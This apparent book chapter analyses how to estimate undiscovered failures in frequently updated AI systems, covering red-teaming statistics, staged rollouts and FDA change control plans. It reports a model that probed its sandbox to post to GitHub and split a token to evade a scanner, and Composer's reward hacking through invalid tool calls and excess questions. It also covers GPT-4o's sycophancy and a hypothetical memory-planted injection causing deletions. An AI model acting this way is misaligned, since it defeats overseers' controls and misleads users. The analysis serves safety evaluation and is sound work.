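VentureBeat reports that FAR.AI, an outside tester, spent 40 hours on ChatGPT Agent and found three partial vulnerabilities. That count could mean that the product was robust, that 40 hours was too short, or that the testers kept looking in the same places. CAISI's attack on the same product is a reason to doubt that it was robust. Interpreting a count of faults requires an estimate of how many further attacks would reveal new ones.

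The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives one. Suppose red-teamers make 2,000 independent attempts on Tern and find 30 types of failure, 12 of them exactly once each. Pick one of the 2,000 attempts at random and pretend that it came last. It would have revealed a new type only if no other attempt had found that type, which is true of 12 attempts. If Tern hasn't changed, the next attempt should be much like this one, so the chance that it reveals a new type is about

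12/2,000 = 0.6%.

If attackers then make 10,000 similar attempts, about 60 will cause a type of failure that the company doesn't know about. If another team also found 30 types in 2,000 attempts but saw each of them at least five times, its estimate would be close to zero.

The estimate is itself uncertain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee that holds however common or rare the different types are. With *N* independent attempts, the estimate is within

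1/*N* + 2.42√(ln(4/*γ*)/*N*)

of the true chance with probability at least 1 − *γ*. For 2,000 attempts and 95% confidence, this is about 11 percentage points, which makes 0.6% look almost meaningless. Bringing the margin down to 0.6 points would take more than 700,000 attempts. But the guarantee has to cover the worst possible case. The usual approximation gives a standard error of only about 0.2 points, unless many types appeared exactly twice.

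Software testers have used this method for some time. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares testing a program to surveying insects in a rainforest, where the number of species seen only once is the best clue to how many remain unseen. Böhme ran a fuzzer, a program that feeds random inputs to other software, on a library for reading image files. The "species" were the different paths an input could take through the code. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the fuzzer had caused no crash, and 447 paths had appeared exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about 7 in a million. A crash would also have counted as a new species, so its estimated chance was no higher. After another 12 hours the estimate was below 1 in a million.

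A fuzzer's inputs don't resemble what people do with a program. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply the same formula to beta testers' reports to estimate how many users will meet a defect nobody has seen. Their estimate, which they call a conservative upper bound, is conservative only on average. In their simulation of 20 equally common defects, it reached or exceeded the true figure 53% of the time with 25 reports and every time with 200. Applying the formula to red-teaming would require a random sample of attackers, which a company can't recruit.

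### Why red-teamers and updates break the estimate

Human red-teamers learn from earlier attempts, so their attempts aren't independent. Suppose one of them finds that a fake disk-error message makes Tern delete files, then gets the same result with 19 rewordings of the message. That failure has now appeared 20 times and no longer counts towards the 12. If everyone on the team does the same with their own discoveries, the estimate falls to zero, even though they have explored nothing new.

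Paying only for the first report of a fault has the opposite effect, because nobody reports that fault again. Thirty reports would then contain 30 faults seen once each, and the formula would give 100%. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas warn against using public defect archives for this reason, and recommend automatically recording every time a user encounters a defect. For red-teaming, that means logging every attempt, including failures and repeats.

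Automated attackers are easier to log, but their attempts aren't independent either. Böhme's fuzzer built on inputs that had already reached new code. Ten minutes into one run, an extrapolation predicted that coverage of the code would rise from 70.5% to 71.7% in the next five minutes, but it rose to 83.3%. AI attackers can instead keep reusing a few strategies. *AutoPI* (2026) reports that GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated red-teamer, settled on a narrow class of strategies when OpenAI trained it against a single defender, and that two of the seven strategies in another system supplied about 80% of its examples. A million attempts by such an attacker could produce a tiny estimate while whole kinds of attack went untried. So a target that never changes makes measurement easier but can narrow the search.

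Public benchmarks have gaps of this kind. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) sorts attacks into 24 combinations of target and technique and finds that three major benchmarks together cover at most six, with no overlap between benchmarks. A Good-Turing estimate from one benchmark would not apply to the combinations it leaves out, just as Böhme's figures apply only to inputs the fuzzer could generate.

An update makes the estimate unreliable even if every attempt was independent. If the team made 1,000 attempts on Tern in March and 1,000 on Tern 2 in April, 12 types that appeared once each might all have come from the March attempts, and the combined estimate of 0.6% would then not apply to either version.

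Fixing a fault can also expose others that were previously unreachable. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 attempts stopped at the same crude failure, in which Tern deleted a folder at the first step. Once the company fixes this, similar attempts get as far as steps two and three, where up to 5% of all attempts could meet new failures. The earlier estimate of 0.6% did not reflect these failures because the crude failure was so common. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas argue that their formula automatically allows for defects that testers cannot yet reach. That is true only until a fix makes those defects reachable. The company then needs new attempts and a new estimate, and the paper accordingly describes each estimate as a snapshot of the software in its current state.

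Testers can also estimate missed failures without sorting them into types. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measured how likely each of 100 to 1,000 test queries was to produce a harmful response, and used the highest of these probabilities to predict the probability for the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This is useful for deciding whether a risk is closer to one in a thousand or one in a million, but the probabilities apply to only one version of a model, so an update makes them out of date too.

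### What a patch closes

To stop the fake disk error from working, the company could block messages that contain "disk full", but the attack would work again with "no space left". It could instead train Tern to distrust error messages, but Tern might then ignore a genuine warning that a folder holds the only backup. Some of the models in Hsu and Arnesen's study seem to have made this mistake.

A patch can lower the success rate of attacks without eliminating a whole method of attack. *AutoPI* reports results for three defences against prompt injection. MELON removed 18.8% of the distinct vulnerabilities, PI-Guard 12.5% and Spotlighting 7.3%. PI-Guard lowered the overall attack success rate the most, so a company that looked only at that rate would have chosen it over MELON. An attacker needs only one working method, and none of the three defences reduced the number of methods that worked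 at least some of the time.

Retests on old attacks tend to favour the new version. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's system card explains that OpenAI built its fixed jailbreak tests from attacks on earlier models, so low scores for those models are expected. To check that Astra had learned to resist more than the old attacks, OpenAI took half of the prompts in each of those tests from an attacker whose output it had kept out of training. It also ran attackers that adapt to the model's replies over several turns. Astra improved on these as well.

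The size of the improvement depended on the attacker. OpenAI's own automated prompt injections came from GPT-Red, the programme it also used to train Astra. Against these, the failure rate fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for Astra, a factor of 18. Gray Swan, an outside company, used 1,810 attacks from its own competitions, with 15 attempts per scenario. At least one attempt succeeded in an estimated 27.0% of scenarios against Sol and 8.5% against Astra, a factor of about three. The measures differ, since the first counts single attempts and the second counts any success in 15, but the gap between the two improvements is large enough to suggest that outside attacks are the better retest.

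These comparisons can't show what any single patch did, because Astra differs from Sol in many ways. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) calls for organisations to verify that each fix introduces no new problem. To do that, the developer would have to make one change at a time and rerun both the old attacks and the ordinary tests after each one.

### Attacks planted in memory

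If a system has memory, an attack planted in one session can take effect in another. Suppose an attacker adds a sentence to the documentation of a public code library, claiming that projects using it never need confirmation before deletions. Tern reads the page while helping a programmer and saves the claim as a note. Three weeks later, the programmer asks Tern to tidy a server, and Tern follows the note and deletes files without asking for confirmation. A monitor that examined only the second session would find an ordinary request from a trusted user.

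OpenAI has tested whether agents follow malicious instructions that they find in stored files. It gave agents a browsing task without an internet connection and left a simulated message board in the browser's stored files. The board contained instructions to misbehave, for instance by disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged in 27% and never followed them. OpenAI repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the rates don't show how often it would happen in ordinary use. The test also differed from a real attack through memory, in which the agents would have saved the instructions themselves.

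Such attacks make a campaign larger. With 200 ways to plant a note and 200 later tasks in which it might act, there are 40,000 pairs to try. To count attempts as independent, the red-teamers also have to start each one from the same state, which means wiping Tern's memory between attempts. Each attempt has to include both sessions, because a wipe between them would erase the note before it could cause a failure.

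A patch also has to undo what an attack has already changed. If the company only stops Tern from saving instructions it finds on web pages, the notes it has already saved will remain in customers' accounts, and a retest on a blank account will pass. The company would have to find and delete those notes. If Tern's nightly training had absorbed the planted text instead, the company would have no note to delete.

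### Fixed targets and rapid response

A stable target helps attackers as well as testers. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and if Tern doesn't change, what the attacker learns from the failures remains useful. A jailbreak that took six hours to develop can then work for anyone who gets a copy. On this view, a developer should change its system often, because freezing it for measurement helps attackers.

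Change in itself offers limited protection, although the argument is right about speed. Gray Swan's attacks came from competitions in the first four months of 2026, before OpenAI released either model, and some still worked on Astra in September. Deliberately strengthening safeguards gives more protection. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and finds that, for some kinds of request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak the one with better safeguards. The institute has still found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested.

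Researchers who study rapid response assume that some attacks will always get through. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) asked how much a developer can learn from a single successful jailbreak. In their method, a language model writes up to 1,000 imitations of the jailbreak with different harmful requests. The developer then trains a filter on the imitations and on harmless requests, and the filter checks each message before the main model receives it.

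They tried this on six attack strategies. After the filter was trained on one example of each, new attacks using the same strategies succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before. Variants the filter had not seen, such as a request in Morse code after training on simpler ciphers, succeeded less than 1/15 as often. The imitations cut the average success rate from 12% to about 1.3%. A filter that searched for patterns in the text also did well on the original strategies but was much weaker against variants, like Tern's block on "disk full".

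The filter refused slightly more harmless requests than before. The increase may be larger in practice, because the researchers measured it on the same collection of conversations that supplied the harmless training examples. They also assumed that the developer would notice a successful jailbreak soon afterwards. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the approach suits harms that build up over many exchanges, and that it may be inadequate when one response can do great damage. Attackers who know how the filter learns might also design attacks around it.

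OpenAI has since made a similar cycle part of its releases. Its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says that the company reproduces reported jailbreaks, mitigates them and tests again, and that automated red-teaming will continue throughout deployment. Before the preview, the company used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 chip to search for universal jailbreaks. For Astra, OpenAI added regression tests, which rerun the jailbreaks from earlier campaigns.

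Peng and colleagues' method lets a developer respond within hours without a model that keeps learning. The developer changes only the filter and leaves the main model's weights fixed, so it knows exactly what it changed. If Tern's nightly training happened to fix a fault, nobody would know which one or whether it would still be fixed a week later. The developer still has to retest after changing a filter, as the GPT-5.5 case shows, but it has far less to retest than after changing the weights.

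### Continuous red-teaming

Majumdar and colleagues argue that red-teaming should continue from the decision to build a system until its retirement. They criticise the industry for concentrating on faults in models and neglecting the products, people and organisations around them. They say that after release, teams should watch for gradual changes in behaviour as well as technical faults, and use what they learn about the product to choose what to test in the model.

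AISI's campaign supports the criticism. By testing the whole product, AISI found configurations that let malicious content in or out without triggering OpenAI's moderation. These were among its most useful findings, and a test of the model alone would have missed them.

The proposal is less convincing as a method. Majumdar and colleagues report no experiments and don't explain how many attempts each new version needs or how far a finding from one version applies to the next. They acknowledge that practices from cybersecurity may not transfer to systems that respond differently each time, and that the tools for tracking faults across a whole system don't exist yet. Continuous testing still needs a stable target, because it replaces one long campaign with many short ones and the system has to stay unchanged during each of them.

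That is manageable for a product whose filters change weekly. If Tern changed every night and the company wanted 2,000 new five-minute attempts on each version, it would need about 21 people working eight hours a day. Automated attackers could do the work, but they tend to settle on a few strategies. Human red-teamers who find new kinds of attack may need weeks, as CAISI and AISI did. The company could give them a frozen copy while the public Tern kept learning, but after two weeks they would be reporting faults in a version that customers no longer used.

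## Staged rollout and the time it needs

In a staged rollout, customers try the new version in their own work, so the developer doesn't need a separate frozen copy for testers. But the version has to stay in service long enough for problems to appear.

### From internal use to full release

Suppose Tern's maker wants to replace Tern with Tern 2. The company's own programmers use Tern 2 for two weeks, so the first failures affect people who can report them in detail. The company then gives Tern 2 to 1% of customers, chosen at random, and leaves the rest on Tern. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide for engineers who run large online services, calls the first group the canary and the second the control. The company compares how often each version deletes without asking and how many customers complain. If Tern 2 does no worse, the company raises its share to 5%, then 25%, then 100%. If Tern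 2 does worse, the company rolls it back by returning the 1% to Tern.

A staged rollout limits the damage from a faulty version. If the version fails 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, 1% of all requests fail. A rise of one percentage point can be hard to notice among other errors, so Google's guide recommends counting failures separately for each version. It also warns against replacing the old version outright and comparing the figures before and after, because after a Monday release that would compare working days with a weekend. Williams and colleagues found that chatbots' misbehaviour rates also shift within a single release, so before-and-after comparisons of chatbots have the same problem.

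Neither version can change during the comparison. Google advises running one canary at a time and notes that a team releasing 20 times a day must make each canary much shorter. If Tern and Tern 2 both learned every night, a difference between them on the tenth day could come from the release or from anything either had learned since.

Developers don't always choose the first users at random. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026, it began with a small group of trusted partners, at the request of the US government. The general release followed 13 days later, along with OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Trusted partners may use a model very differently from the public, so a good result with them is weaker evidence than the same result with a random 1% of users.

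### The staged publication of GPT-2

"Staged release" also has an older meaning in AI. In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, from smallest to largest: 124 million weights in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, explains that the company held back the larger models because it feared people would use them for fake news, impersonation and spam.

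Each stage of GPT-2's release therefore brought a different, more capable model, while each stage of a modern rollout brings the same version to more people. OpenAI had no control group, and it couldn't roll back a release because anyone could download and keep the weights. The delay between releases gave researchers time to study misuse. A trouble-free release of the 355-million-parameter model was only indirect evidence about a model four times the size, so outside partners also examined the larger models before their release. In one study, people rated the credibility of GPT-2's text at 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI wrote that the small final increase made it more willing to release the largest model.

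The delay was of limited use even for that purpose. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. In 2022, Stability AI tried to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as an online service before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### How long a rare harm takes to appear

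Suppose Tern 2 causes a serious harm once in 100,000 conversations, and the first stage of its rollout sees 10,000 conversations a day. If the conversations are independent and Tern 2 doesn't change, the approximation from the deletion test gives the chance of at least one case in *n* conversations as

1 − e^(−*n*/100,000).

This reaches 95% when *n* is about 300,000, which takes 30 days. The last column of the table shows the 3/*n* bound for a stage in which no case appears.

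| Time in the first stage | Conversations | Chance of at least one case | Highest rate still possible if none appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 2,083 | 2% | 1 in 700 |
| 1 day | 10,000 | 10% | 1 in 3,300 |
| 7 days | 70,000 | 50% | 1 in 23,000 |
| 30 days | 300,000 | 95% | 1 in 100,000 |

A version that the company replaces after five hours will almost certainly leave service before it causes the harm. The company could combine the records of 144 successive versions, which would cover the same 300,000 conversations in 30 days. This works if the versions all behave alike. Suppose instead that the first 143 never cause the harm and the newest causes it once in 2,000 conversations, which is 50 times the rate in the example. The combined record would still have a 35% chance of being clean. It would then be good evidence about the average of the 144 versions, but only the newest would still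 be in use.

Thirty days is also optimistic because it assumes that monitoring catches every case. If it catches only half, the stage has to last 60 days. And if the old version sometimes caused the same harm, one case is weak evidence that the new version is worse. Suppose Tern's rate was 1 in 100,000 and Tern 2 has doubled it. The company should expect six cases in 30 days instead of three, but an unchanged version would produce six or more about 8% of the time. The company would need more than five months to tell the two rates apart reliably.

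Rare harms appear sooner when a system has more traffic. Cursor says its Tab model, which suggests code as a programmer types, handles over 400 million requests a day. That is about 83 million requests in five hours, so a harm that occurred once in 100,000 requests would happen more than 800 times. Recognising it would depend on what Cursor records, and the company mainly describes recording which suggestions users accept or reject.

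The company behind Tern could find problems sooner by starting with more customers. If Tern 2 went straight to everyone and had 10 million conversations a day, the first case would probably occur within the hour. If staff then needed two days to recognise the problem and a third day to roll back, about 300 cases would occur before the rollback was complete. At 10,000 conversations a day, the same three days would add 0.3 cases on average. A small stage protects users mainly while the company is reacting.

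A company can gather evidence about a new version without exposing users to it through traffic teeing, which means sending the new version a copy of each request and discarding its answers. This suits a chatbot better than an agent, because an agent's later requests depend on the results of its earlier actions. Google also warns that copied traffic is unreliable for systems that store information from one request to the next.

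### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

All these calculations assume the company is counting the right thing. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update got through every stage of the company's review.

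OpenAI had already made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year since its launch. For each one, OpenAI trained the model on examples of good answers and then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made sycophancy worse because users sometimes prefer agreement.

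Before release, OpenAI ran its usual offline tests, including maths, coding and personality, and the results were generally good. It then ran an A/B test, which compares two versions on different groups of people at the same time, and the small number of users who received the update seemed to like it. Some of the experts who try out each new model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of the tests it used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. It had to weigh good test results against the unease of a few testers, and it released the update.

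The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished on Friday. OpenAI monitored early use over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed ChatGPT's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began returning all users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. One user wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026).

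Slower expansion would have exposed fewer people while OpenAI worked out what was wrong. A longer A/B test might not have helped, because the users in it said they liked the new version, and more of them would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* summarises a 2026 study in *Science* that similarly found that 2,400 participants preferred flattering answers to their personal dilemmas and came away more convinced that they were right. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's post of the same title, argues that the company's biggest mistake was relying on automated tests and A/B results over the testers' judgment.

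Some of the harm also takes time to develop. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A thumbs-up given within seconds of an answer can't show whether the user regrets acting on it a month later.

Even the comparison with the old version may have been misleading. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* quotes Sam Altman as saying that "the last couple of" updates had made the personality too sycophantic. If so, the control group was already using a version that had become more sycophantic, and the A/B test measured only the effect of the latest update.

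OpenAI made one update on a known date, tested a fixed candidate and had the previous version ready. This made the failure much easier to repair, since the company knew which change to suspect and which version to restore. If ChatGPT had instead been learning continually, with nightly updates from thumbs-up ratings, those ratings would have rewarded flattery in the same way, but the model could have changed gradually over weeks, with no particular release to make testers uneasy.

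### Behaviour as a reason to stop a release

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with deception, hallucination or personality as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence came from testers' impressions and the A/B results were good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a version early, and announce small updates along with their known limitations.

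At least some of this has happened. Interim updates now come with their own safety reports, such as OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) for August and *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) for October. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, telling CBS News that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (*OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model had become worse at being honest about what it had or hadn't done and at asking permission before going ahead with tasks. Tern's deletion test checks for failures to ask permission.

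OpenAI doesn't stop every release that makes something worse. *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了*, from 华尔街见闻, reports that GPT-6 Luna scored 0.734 on an OpenAI test of whether a model encourages emotional dependence in users under 18, down from 0.927 for GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI released GPT-6 Luna to free users anyway. On 29 October it updated the model to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae reports that the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model. Its score on HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult health questions, dropped from 27.2 to 22.8. Unlike in April 2025, OpenAI had measured and published these regressions. It judged the updates worth releasing, and outsiders can now use its own figures to dispute that judgement.

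### Composer's five-hour versions

Cursor has gone much further in shortening the time between versions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company trains Composer, its coding agent, on users' reactions. Each cycle collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current checkpoint. Software turns these sessions into reward signals, based for example on what happened to the agent's edits, and a training step adjusts all the weights. Cursor then runs the new checkpoint on its test suites, including its own CursorBench, and releases it if there is no significant regression. A cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. A later product page, *Introducing Composer 2.5*, still describes this practice.

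Cursor moves this quickly because reinforcement learning works best when the model in training is the one that produced the data. Data from an older version makes training harder, and the model becomes more likely to push a rewarded behaviour past the point where it helps. A 30-day first stage would defeat the purpose, because the feedback would be a month old by the time Cursor used it.

Cursor reported three results from an A/B test of Composer 1.5. The agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the wait for a response fell by 10.3%. Cursor published these figures without the number of users or a margin of error. The first two resemble the feedback that Composer learns from, so they are the measures most likely to improve. None of the three measures covers rare harms, such as a deleted database or a security flaw that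 nobody notices until later.

Jackson and colleagues also describe two cases of reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers want. Composer often has to call tools, for instance to read a file or run a command. In one case, Cursor originally left invalid tool calls out of the training data, so Composer learned to avoid a bad score by deliberately making an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad examples.

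In the second case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. It learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Asking is often right, as in Tern's deletion test, so the problem was hard to see in any one conversation. But nothing in the reward discouraged Composer from asking too much, and the share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

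Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real use increases the incentive to cheat but makes cheating harder to get away with. In a simulated environment, a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Real users complain when their work isn't done, so each attempted hack in effect produces a bug report. Training on real use also keeps Composer from behaving well in a test and differently with users, because the test is its work with those users.

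This argument is strongest for harms that users notice quickly and dislike, such as a failed tool call. The GPT-4o update went wrong because many users liked what they got, and a programmer may likewise be pleased with code that contains a hidden security flaw. Jackson and colleagues make their claim only for rewards that capture what users truly want, and OpenAI's reward failed to do that. The editing case also came to light through a trend across many checkpoints, and comparing one checkpoint with the previous one might have shown almost nothing.

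Feedback will also take longer as agents do longer jobs. Composer's users currently respond within about an hour of a suggested edit, but Cursor expects future agents to work in the background and return to the user only once every few hours or less often. If a programmer discovers the next morning that an agent has damaged a project, Cursor may have replaced the version responsible four times. The company is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, each of which would have less traffic. If the 2,083 conversations in the earlier example were divided equally among 100 versions, each version would have about 21 in five hours.

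### Internal use of a long-running model

Google advises that a canary should last at least as long as the longest single task. This is easy for a web page that loads in a second, but some agents now work for days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes what happened when the company let its staff use a model that had earlier disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry and was designed to work on its own for very long periods.

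OpenAI's existing tests had not covered the failures that followed. In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions called for a submission on the code-sharing site GitHub, and the model followed those instead. Its sandbox was supposed to block this. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and posted its results publicly.

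In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using an access token, a kind of password. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them while its program was running, so the scanner never detected the whole token. It openly said this was to get around the scanner. A control that checks one action at a time can allow each of those steps, even though nobody would have approved the result.

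OpenAI paused internal access. It built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to keep its instructions in mind better during long runs. It also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user has looked at it. To check the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the misses to be of low severity. One was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop if it had not timed out. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

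OpenAI takes this as support for releasing in stages, because limited use exposed faults that testing had missed. That is fair, and the pause served its purpose. But OpenAI gave no failure rates, and the replay used the kind of cases the safeguards were built to catch, so it doesn't show how the safeguards handle new kinds. A few weeks of limited use may also include few runs as long as those in which the faults appeared.

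The GitHub case also shows that internal use can affect outsiders. An agent that can reach the internet can harm people who never agreed to try it, at any stage of the rollout. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added an alignment evaluation that a model has to pass before staff may use it.

### Early users and later users

Even with the right measures and enough traffic, a first stage shows only how the system works for the people in it. Volunteers for an early version are probably more interested in AI than most users and more forgiving of its faults. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests that a neutral third party should decide who gets early access, which would reveal a wider range of uses. This would also help auditors who fear losing access if they publish unflattering results. For an ordinary product, choosing the 1% of users at random has much of the same benefit.

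Choosing customers at random, however, doesn't reveal failures that take longer than the stage to develop. Suppose Tern's maker introduces the memory feature to a random 1% of customers and watches them for 30 days. If each customer has about 20 sessions, each copy of Tern ends the first stage with notes from only about 20 sessions. The copy used by Ben, who kept complaining about questions, reached its 31% failure rate only after 100 sessions. At this pace that would take five months, and the company would have finished its rollout long before then.

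Expanding to more customers wouldn't reveal the problem sooner, because the new customers would start with empty memories. With a frozen system, 1,000 people using it for a day give much the same evidence as 100 people using it for ten days, but a system with memory also has to be observed in accounts that have been used for a long time. To do that, the company could keep its first group of customers several months ahead of everyone else, or fill test accounts with long histories, though realistic ones are hard to make.

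If Tern also learned from all its customers through shared weights, expanding the release would change what it learned. During the first stage, its training data would come from the 1%. If these were volunteers who read every suggestion carefully, Tern might learn to ask more often. After the full release, most of the data would come from hurried programmers who accept whatever saves time. Tern would change as it learned from them, and the first-stage results would no longer describe the system in use.

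Memory also lets the canary affect the control. In Google's example, a user's first request goes to the new version and the second goes to the old one. The new version's answer can change what the user asks next, and so affect the old version's results. If Tern and Tern 2 share a customer's notes, a note that Tern 2 saves can make Tern delete without asking. Both failure rates then rise, and the comparison shows no difference. To avoid this, the company has to keep each customer on one version and give the two versions separate memories. It should check the failure rates themselves as well as the difference between them.

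### What a rollback leaves behind

A company can return to the old version quickly if it has kept that version running. Google describes running two complete copies of a service so that a rollback only requires redirecting traffic, though keeping both copies takes twice the computing resources. GPT-4o's rollback took about a day because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. Changing the standing instructions had been faster, but it left the faulty weights in place.

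A rollback restores the weights and software, but not necessarily anything the new version has written. Suppose Tern 2 saves overbroad notes for a month before the company returns to Tern. Tern will then read notes that it would never have written, and nobody has tested Tern with such notes. The company could restore every customer's notes from the day before the release, but customers would lose the useful notes that Tern 2 saved. It could instead label each note with the version that wrote it and delete or review only those from Tern 2. Even then, notes that Tern writes after the rollback may build on a project that Tern 2 reorganised.

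When a model learns every night, the company also has to decide how far to roll it back. If Composer's habit of asking too many questions had developed over several weeks, restoring the checkpoint from five hours earlier would have left almost all of the habit in place.

Other effects are outside the company's control. OpenAI quickly closed its model's unauthorised submission on GitHub, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited it, and Claude Opus 4.7 used the method in an entry of its own. The information was harmless, but if an agent published a customer's password or a method for breaking into a common program, people who had seen it would still know it after the page was closed. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o also could not change decisions people had already made on ChatGPT's advice.

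Data that a model deletes may be gone for good, even if the model is replaced. Soon after GPT-5.6 Sol's general release, two users reported that it had irreversibly deleted their data without being told to, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits it "didn't get everything quite right" with ChatGPT Work launch*. An OpenAI employee replied that he had never seen anything like it, but the company's system card described a comparable case, which began when a user authorised the deletion of three named virtual machines and the model couldn't find those names. Two reports are too few to estimate how often this happens.

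For harms of this kind, the developer has to act before the first stage begins. Tern's maker could have Tern 2 move files to a recoverable folder instead of deleting them, and keep them there longer than the first stage lasts. An unwanted deletion on day 2 could then still be reversed when the company noticed the pattern on day 30.

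## Approving updates in advance

Tern's maker can't have an outside reviewer approve a new version of Tern every night, but it could ask the reviewer to approve the update process once. The company and the reviewer would agree on which changes the company may make, which tests every update has to pass, and what the company does when an update fails. The company could then release any update within those limits without a new review. Medical device regulators have done the most to put this into practice.

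### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls such an agreement a predetermined change control plan. Akin Gump's *FDA Finalizes PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2024) traces the concept to a 2019 FDA white paper. Congress gave the plans a legal basis in 2022. The FDA finalised its guidance for AI devices in December 2024, adding a section on version control, according to RAPS (2024). It issued the current text in August 2025.

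The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends a plan in three parts. The table gives invented examples of each part for two programs. One looks for skin cancer in photographs, and the other is Tern, treated as if the same rules applied to coding assistants.

| Part of the plan | Skin-cancer program | Tern |
|---|---|---|
| Planned changes | Retraining on photographs from new cameras | Retraining every night on accepted suggestions, with no new tools |
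| Method for developing, testing and releasing them | Each update must find at least 90% of melanomas in unseen photographs, for every skin tone | Each update may cause at most 3 unrequested deletions in 1,170 test tasks |
| Assessment of their impact | Photographs from a new camera may make dark moles harder to judge | Hurried customers may teach Tern to stop asking |

The plan should also state whether the software will apply changes automatically and whether every copy will get the same changes. Under a change plan, the maker can do all the training in its own laboratory and send out a version that has passed the tests. Readers can take a headline such as Yesil Science's *FDA Approves Self-Updating Cancer Planning AI* (2026) to mean that the device rewrites itself in the hospital.

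The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it authorises both, the maker can release the planned updates without a new application for each one. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) says the guidance also covers changes that still need an application and has a flowchart for identifying them. A maker can't use a plan to give the device a new purpose, so the skin-cancer program couldn't start diagnosing rashes.

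An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff without specialist training take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020, and the agency's 2021 action plan for AI software highlighted the maker's use of a change plan. The authorisation shows that a maker and a regulator can agree on a plan. To judge whether the plan kept later updates safe, outsiders would need test results for the versions released under it.

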